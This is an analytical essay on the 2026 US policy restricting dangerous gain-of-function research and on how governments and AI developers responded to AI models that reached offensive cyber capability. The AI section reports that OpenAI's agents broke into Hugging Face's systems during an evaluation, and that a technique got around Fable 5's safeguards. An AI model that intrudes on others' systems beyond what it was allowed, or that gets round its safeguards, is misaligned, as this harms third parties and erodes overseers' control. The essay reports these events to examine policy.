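Under the policy, research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

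1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

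The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Whether research qualifies depends mostly on this condition, because much ordinary microbiology produces one of the seven outcomes. For example, laboratories routinely give bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance to identify which cells have taken up new DNA.

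The policy defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or toxin, natural or synthetic, that can harm a living thing. It has no list of pathogens, so it covers coronaviruses, which the 2012 policy left out. But researchers have to predict both what an experiment will produce and how bad the consequences could be.

### Prohibited and "potential" research

Some experiments might produce one of the seven outcomes without being designed to. The policy calls these "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and allows agencies to fund them after a review. The table assumes that the societal consequences could be serious.

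| What experts expect of the experiment | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| A listed outcome is the aim, has already occurred or is a substantial risk | Prohibited |
| A listed outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" | Possible after independent review |
| A listed outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely | Ordinary funding rules |

The policy does not define "substantial risk" or put a number on "non-trivial". Suppose experts see a 5% chance that an altered virus will spread more easily. One reviewer might call that non-trivial and let the project go forward for funding, while another might call it substantial and end the project. The 2017 framework had a similar problem with "reasonably anticipated". The wording matters more in the new policy, because work judged to pose a substantial risk gets no federal money.

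The reviewers' task is also narrower than under the 2017 framework, which let them approve the enhancement of a dangerous virus. They now have to make sure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote complicates this with an instruction to weigh benefits against possible harm when research will contribute to medical countermeasures. The text supports two readings of the footnote. A reviewer could conclude that a large enough benefit removes a project from the prohibited category, or that no benefit can exempt a project that meets the definition, because the definition mentions only harm.

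### Mirror organisms in a footnote

Another footnote specifies that the outcome of making an agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms". The US government has therefore barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made, based on the indirect evidence about mirror life. Most of the other outcomes have precedents. By 2011, virologists had made H5N1 influenza spread between ferrets, and a team led by a government scientist worked on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

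The bar costs almost nothing today, though in 2019 it could have blocked the National Science Foundation's grant for work towards mirror cells.

The footnote covers creating organisms but does not mention their precursors. A mirror ribosome, the step at which some biologists would stop, cannot infect anyone or copy itself, so it is probably not a biological agent under the policy. A project to build one would also be very unlikely to produce a whole organism within the grant period. Reviewers could call the work "potential" research only if they considered what other people might do with its results. The policy gives them some grounds for this, because it counts an "information hazard" as a possible societal consequence, but it does not specify how far ahead they should look.

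The policy also does not name a finding that would end the prohibition. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider new risks and any problems in carrying it out. The review instructions do not mention evidence that a danger was smaller than feared.

### From proposal to grant

A proposal goes through six steps.

1. Attestation. The lead researcher decides whether the work meets either definition and confirms the decision in writing. This applies to everyone who seeks federal money for life sciences research, including people who never handle germs. An official at the university or company certifies the application, under penalty of law.
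2. First analysis. If the work might meet a definition, the researcher and a panel at the institution analyse its risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. The panel must have at least five members who know the science and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it.
3. Agency check. The funding agency reads the attestation and looks for dangerous work that the researcher missed or left out.
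4. Full assessment. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the researcher and the panel write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment that are needed to keep it out of the prohibited category.
5. Independent review. A single board, serving all the agencies, studies these documents and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
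6. Monitoring. The institution's panel checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

It is sensible to leave the full assessment until an agency is interested, because this spares most researchers whose proposals would fail anyway from writing one. The 90-day deadline applies only to the board. The institution's panel and the funding agency have no deadlines, so the whole process could take much longer. In a declared health or farming emergency, or where national security is at stake, agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days.

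The board's members will include scientists, doctors and specialists in ethics, law enforcement and national security. The government must publish their names, and the board must report each year on its recommendations. The agency still decides on funding, and the policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees with the board.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and so can their institutions. The same penalties can apply to a researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected dangerous result, which is harsher than punishing only those who hide one.

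The policy allows, but does not require, the board to audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year to find false or mistaken ones. If the board audited 25% every year, a researcher who wrongly attested "no" once a year would have a 68% chance of at least one audit in four years. At 5%, the chance would be about 19%. If the agencies received a hypothetical 10,000 negative attestations in a year, auditing 25% of them would mean 2,500 checks. The 2017 framework led to three reviews in five years, so the board would need a far larger staff than its predecessors to approach the maximum.

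Even a low audit rate changes the researcher's incentives. Admitting that an experiment might be dangerous still delays the work by months, but the threat of a five-year ban makes it riskier to deny the danger. The threat may also persuade cautious scientists to choose another subject.

### Three invented proposals

Suppose a chemist applies for money to test a short mirror-image strand of RNA as a cancer drug. The strand cannot copy itself or infect anyone. The chemist attests on a form that the research meets neither definition, and the proposal goes on to ordinary scientific review. Apart from the form, the policy requires at most an audit.

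A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis is much harder to classify. A microbiologist plans to expose the bacteria to a new antibiotic and examine the survivors to learn which mutations protect them. The experiment is meant to produce resistant bacteria, which is a listed outcome, so the classification depends on the possible consequences. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and other antibiotics would probably still kill a strain that resisted only the new one. An escape would therefore be unlikely to overwhelm hospitals, and a confident researcher could reasonably attest "no".

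The middle category, "potential" research, does not really fit an experiment that aims at a listed outcome, though someone more cautious might prefer to use it and let the board decide. The policy prohibits such a study if the consequences could be serious and does not restrict it otherwise. The review can help mainly by changing the study. The institution's panel might suggest a weakened strain that cannot cause disease, or samples from patients whose infections are already resistant. Either change could make the work safer, though a weakened strain might behave differently from the one that makes people ill.

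In the last case, a computational biologist wants to train an AI model to design viral genomes and will test the designs only with other software. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, so the project still needs an attestation. The answer on the attestation is "no" because a genome on a computer is not a biological agent. The answer is the same even if the model designs viruses that would be dangerous to make.

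The result would change if the biologist planned to build one of the viruses, because the project would then face the same test as any other work with a virus. It would also change if a partner in a country of concern joined, because federal funding would then be prohibited even if the work remained entirely computational. The policy is therefore stricter about who takes part in computational research than about what they design.

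### The exemption for computational work

The policy states that purely computational research "is not prohibited", including research that designs new forms of biological agents. There is a good case for this, because software cannot infect anyone and vaccine developers use many of the same tools as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. The Trump administration also wants more AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Instead of restricting computational research, OSTP will convene officials from several agencies to monitor the combination of AI and biology, but the policy gives them no power to stop a project.

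The exemption is easiest to defend if it is difficult to turn a computer's design into a real virus. That assumption became weaker in 2026. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that scientists recently showed that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. This is only a proxy test of whether AI can help to create a biological weapon, because a novel virus is not necessarily dangerous. Guerra wants several layers of defence in place before such weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective".

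If designs increasingly work, having a design file becomes closer to having the virus itself, except for the laboratory work needed to build it. The policy controls this laboratory work well where it is federally funded. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report privately funded work of this kind once a year. But a private laboratory with no federal support is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. Such a laboratory could build a virus from a design that an exempt project had published. The exemption therefore fits badly with the policy's concern about information hazards, since a published design could be one.

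The companies that sell DNA to such a laboratory could also stop it. Trump's order set a 90-day deadline for revising federal rules on screening DNA orders and a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding. The July 2026 policy still leaves private research to a working group and states that further legislation is necessary. In June 2026, according to Nextgov, technology executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA.

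Screening DNA orders has an advantage over reviewing software because it affects only people who are trying to make something, but it would work less well against someone who could make DNA without ordering it. The exemption also leaves the government without a list of the projects that worry it most. Short notifications from anyone using federal money to train a model on features such as immune escape would give it that list without delaying the research.

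### The policy of 2024

The July 2026 policy replaced the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. The Biden administration issued the earlier policy in May 2024 and gave laboratories a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Trump signed an order to revise or replace it.

| | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Keep the benefits of research while minimising its risks | Stop research whose risks outweigh its benefits |
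| Most dangerous work | Strictest level of oversight | No federal funding |
| Reviewers | Institutions and the agencies that fund the work | Institutions, funding agencies and one independent board |
| Computational work | Voluntary guidance | No prohibition unless it involves an entity of concern |
| Urgent work | Waiver | Review within 30 days |
| Time to prepare | One year | About four to six months |

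The new policy describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, which is only partly right because the strictest category of the 2024 policy already applied whichever pathogen researchers started with. The prohibition and the independent board are clearer changes.

Some people who wanted strict rules praised the 2024 policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had called the 2017 framework a small step forward, gave it an A minus and found it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. He was mainly disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a New York Times opinion piece that called the policy the world's most robust governance of such research, although imperfect. The piece called for Congress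 to extend the policy to privately funded work, and for rules on AI tools. The 2026 policy does not extend to privately funded work or include rules on AI tools.

### The paused projects

The suspension that began in 2025 gives some idea of how officials may apply the seven outcomes, because Trump's order used a very similar list. On 18 June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told everyone it funded to search their own work for dangerous gain-of-function research by the end of the month. Its notice, *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), added that NIH would accept no requests for exceptions.

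The best account of what followed is Reardon's report in *Science*, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which described the reaction to the new policy on 29 July. A Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others involved no pathogens, only the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and scientists could not see why NIH had stopped them. NIH has since paused at least several more projects.

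Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, examined the tuberculosis projects and counted at least 22. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the outcome on resistance to treatment. Most of the 22 used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others were attempts to weaken the bacterium. The group cites a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after NIH's own reviewers had judged them safe.

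The group advocates for this research, so it had reason to emphasise the benefits, but its count matches Reardon's. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, while an escaped strain would spread slowly and doctors could usually treat it. Pausing this research therefore gives up large benefits for a small reduction in danger. A ban on making mirror organisms gives up almost nothing and guards against an irreversible disaster. The same list of outcomes covers both cases, even though they belong at opposite ends of any ranking that weighs lost benefits against reduced danger.

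The 2026 policy could correct this if reviewers take its wording seriously. Trump's order did not define "significant societal consequences". The policy does, with overwhelmed hospitals as an example, and most tuberculosis studies would probably not meet that standard. In other respects, the policy covers more research. The order covered research that seeks or achieves a listed outcome, and the policy adds research with a substantial risk of achieving one.

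### The critics and the government's answer

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told Reardon that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", so he cannot tell what it will prohibit. His criticism is telling because he has argued for years that controls on such research are too weak, and he called the 2024 rules clear.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The policy's text gives only limited support for this claim about motive, since it explicitly allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. Her stronger point, reported by 虎嗅网, is that scientists often do an experiment because they don't know what will happen. The 24-hour notice deals fairly well with surprises, as long as researchers recognise them,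 but it does not help someone who has to decide, before applying, whether an unknown result is a "substantial" risk.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had already objected in writing to the suspensions in July 2025, arguing that the paused research already received a high level of review. After the new policy came out, ASM warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. ASM represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but the tuberculosis pauses show that its worry is realistic. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone else from misusing a published result.

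Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The Government Accountability Office identified a gap in 2023, when it found that the old framework may have let risky research escape review. Her second question is harder to answer. The funding agencies set up the board, its members can include government officials, and the Executive Office of the President has the final say over every agency's plans for carrying out the policy. The board may therefore not be independent of the administration, although it will be independent of the office that wants to fund a project.

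The government's main defence is that funders should not judge their own projects. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to do so, as 虎嗅网 reports. In NIH's official statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) stressed that this was the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also argued that some research is too risky to do at all and that everyone in biomedical research should assess risks. These are reasonable answers to people who want no new oversight, but they do not answer Lipsitch, who wants strict oversight and objects that nobody can tell where the line is.

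### Waiting for the guidance

Agencies could resolve much of this uncertainty when they explain how they will interpret the policy. The policy sets conflicting deadlines for that guidance, 180 days in one section and 120 in another. Counting from 20 July, the shorter period ended on 17 November 2026 and the longer one ends on 16 January 2027. The agencies' 90-day deadline for setting up the independent board fell in the second half of October.

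It is unclear whether the agencies met either of the deadlines that have passed. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. The page also carried a draft biosafety policy for public comment, but that draft would replace NIH's older rules on recombinant DNA. By early December, no agency appeared to have published its guidance on dangerous gain-of-function research.

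Starting the review late hurts researchers more than officials. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when both the guidance and the board are in place. If either is still missing, a tuberculosis project that NIH paused in the summer of 2025 has now waited well over a year for a review that is supposed to take 90 days. The 2014 pause also overran. The government could have limited the harm by letting agencies release obviously low-risk projects immediately, or by returning paused projects to the earlier rules if it missed its deadline.

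## What happened when an AI cyber capability moved from forecast to fact

When an AI model first broke into a simulated company network unaided, in April 2026, the US government had no procedure for deciding what to do next, whereas biologists waiting for the new US review board can already read the policy behind it. Officials devised a procedure for AI over the next four months, while developers kept releasing stronger models. Security experts had been predicting such a model for years, so the episode is a fair test of how much early preparation helps when a predicted capability turns out to be real.

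### Rules in place before April 2026

AI companies made the first preparations. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework with levels for cyber capability. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as "High" on that scale, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Google DeepMind also had a critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy listed cyber operations only as something to investigate, and none of the four thresholds in its July 2026 policy covers hacking.

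California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they test for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, which thresholds they use and what they will do when a model reaches one. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. SB 53 therefore covers capabilities that nobody has demonstrated yet. However, developers choose their own thresholds and responses. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

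Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but its duties do not start until January 2027, so it required nothing in April 2026. The legislature had passed a stricter version that prohibited the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated a text much closer to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest on capabilities that do not exist yet. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk for cyber offence and three other dangers. At least one of those levels must be beyond what the model can already do, and developers must estimate when their models will reach it. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed,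 and Meta refused. The European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine developers, or to have a model withdrawn, until 2 August 2026.

The US government had only testing agreements, which let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing results. By April, then, several organisations had a duty or a right to look for dangerous cyber capabilities, but no American official was responsible for deciding what to do if they found one.

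### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners. These included government agencies as well as companies. According to *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the limited release gave defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems before others had a similar tool.

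The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three out of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

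Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the test showed that the model could succeed but not how reliably. The network was also an easy target, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. As with gene drives, whether the capability had been demonstrated depended on how people defined it.

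Evidence soon came from more than one company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

AI cyber capability grew faster than forecasters had expected. AISI measures cyber ability by how long a task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that projection too. A government that had planned around the November forecast would have responded late, even though the forecast correctly predicted growth.

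### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration had favoured rapid innovation with few rules. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described them as a sharp change of approach. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that approves medicines. President Trump abandoned a draft order in May. On 2 June he signed a similar one, with a government review period of 30 days instead of 90, according to Tom's Hardware.

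Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out the following arrangement:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of cyber capability and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are above the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
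4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. The order also told several departments to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The clearinghouse would be useful whichever model was the most dangerous. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the coming budget.

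### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released a popular model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, alongside a related model called Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the government sent the company a letter forbidding any foreign national from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers.

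Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether the danger was greater than Anthropic described.

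Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The department did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names a 2018 law on exports with both civilian and military uses as the most likely basis. That law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such letters fairly often for computer chips bound for China, but never so broadly.

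The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that global access to Fable 5 resumed. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. SecureBio adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Meanwhile, in late June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, though they did not order it to, as Anthropic had been ordered. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved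 customers during cybersecurity review*. The limits ended in early July, after government testers had examined the model and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer their questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* of 8 July 2026.

Within a month, and before the official procedure existed, different offices had used different tools to restrict models from two leading developers. The GPT-5.6 review went more smoothly, at least for the public, because officials acted before anyone depended on the model. Recalling Fable 5 cut off existing customers, and it could not have worked if Anthropic had let people download the model.

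### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline, but would not disclose the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the contents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

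People briefed on the text told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it covers only closed models (those that developers keep on their own servers) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. They said officials from several agencies would conduct the 30-day review, during which developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

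Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile government could learn what American agencies look for. The reasons for keeping the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners secret are less clear. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that secrecy favours the big companies, which have read the rules, and notes that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

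CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

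### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the December test

Later that week, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating under its own threshold for an upcoming model, Astra. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

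OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model at that level, and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cyber functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

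The public version therefore depends on its safeguards. When OpenAI tested known tricks for getting round them, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The roughly one in 12 requests that Astra didn't refuse would still face other safeguards, including monitoring of users.

AISI independently confirmed the rating on 1 December, when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It had spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network that follows many of the practices security experts recommend and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures.

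| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs make it likely that the true success rate is above 78%, which is far stronger evidence than April's three in ten. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

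The test also had limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Another evaluator, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one of its test suites, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

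AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but did not publish the results until the model had been on sale for about two weeks. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months. Until AISI published, customers and network defenders had to take OpenAI's word for the rating. The four days of testing also suggest that a 30-day review is long enough if the test is ready, but it is far too short if the government first has to build a harder test, which took AISI five months.

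### What the company thresholds achieved

The best outcome of the spring was that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back and let defenders see it first. Anthropic had no threshold for cyber capability, so it relied on testers who could recognise the danger and managers willing to give up sales. Years of working with thresholds for other dangers may have helped with both. SecureBio calls the result "an ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

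Astra is better evidence for thresholds. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical well before it had a model that might meet it, and it acted within a day of deciding it could not rule out that rating. This is how an if-then commitment should work, and it partly answers the complaint that commercial pressure usually defeats voluntary restraint. But OpenAI also decided for itself, less than four weeks after announcing the concern, that the safeguards were good enough.

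The government lacked a procedure, and neither company's decisions could provide one. Officials had access to models before April, and they helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before its launch. But they had no agreed standard for how good safeguards must be, nobody with clear authority to apply one, and no way for the developer to respond. They could have settled all three before Mythos, because none depends on how a particular model works. SB 53 and the EU code did not provide these either, since neither gave officials power over a release that April.

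### Speed and coverage compared

Executive Order 14409 is one of the demonstration-triggered rules. It came after models had been observed finding real software flaws and taking over a test network, but before any known attack of that kind had done serious harm. The 30-day review is pre-emptive for each new model because officials examine the model before anyone has used it, but the government created the category of covered models only after the danger was clear.

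| Kind of rule | Example | Timing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | OpenAI's framework | 28 months before Mythos Preview | Several dangers, at one company |
| Pre-emptive | EU code of practice | 9 months before | Four dangers, at companies that sign |
| Pre-emptive | SB 53 | 3 months before | Several dangers, at all large developers |
| Demonstration-triggered | Executive Order 14409 | Order 8 weeks after; framework within 4 months | Cyber capability, in closed models, at willing companies |
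| Post-incident | Detailed safety rules in biology | Mostly 2 to 3 years after the incident | Often little more than the last failure |

Eight weeks is very fast by the standards of other fields. The US policy that followed the ferret influenza experiments took six months. The president could act quickly because an order for a voluntary scheme needs no vote in Congress. But the models also improved quickly. In the eight months after Mythos Preview, they went from beating a weak network in three attempts out of ten to beating a hardened one every time, and the framework arrived about halfway through that period.

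Acting that quickly meant covering less. Like the influenza policy, the order is limited largely to the capability that had been demonstrated. It does not cover biological weapons or AI that speeds up AI research, both of which the company frameworks had included for years. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

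The administration's most serious omission may be open models. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. In 2025, AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that lag still held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. AISI has since measured a shorter lag, but warns that this does not predict how soon open models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability. The administration's choice is easier to understand as a matter of competition, because most of the leading open models are Chinese and no American framework would bind their developers.

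Reviews under the framework also come too late to prevent some accidents. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and tightening its controls, a much faster response than any post-incident rule in biology. A government review would probably not have prevented the break-in, because officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. SB 53's requirement to report on internal use addresses this danger more directly, but a summary sent to the state every few months would not stop an agent either.

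### Preparing for the same moment in biology

SecureBio wants the government to prepare now for a "Bio Mythos", a model that reaches dangerous biological capability. It proposes three measures. Independent evaluators would examine any model that the government buys or uses, and developers who submit models and fix the problems they find would get some protection from lawsuits. Technical bodies would standardise the tests so that scores can be compared across models. Developers would by default withhold advanced biological capabilities from users whose identity has not been verified.

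SecureBio's main evidence is its own index, which combines several biology tests and shows frontier models improving steadily. A reader of the article asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a novice more dangerous in a real laboratory. The negative result of the trial with 153 novices gives reason to doubt that it does. SecureBio accepts that biological danger will probably emerge gradually rather than at a clear threshold. It would therefore be hard to create a biological version of AISI's test, in which a model either takes over the network or does not.

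The case for preparing is even stronger in biology than it was for hacking. A 30-day window is long enough for a four-day cyber test, but not for a laboratory trial that takes months to run and analyse. Early access would also help defenders less. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and give to people. Officials could therefore not count on improvising as they did in June. SecureBio makes tests of this kind and might gain from its first two proposals, but both proposals are cheap and would produce useful information even if the feared model never came.

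### Who should set the standard, and who should apply it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, would keep the order but amend it. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

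These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners is the easier reform to support. Early access to the best model is very valuable to a bank or a power company, and at present a firm that isn't given access cannot find out why.

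### The case for keeping review voluntary

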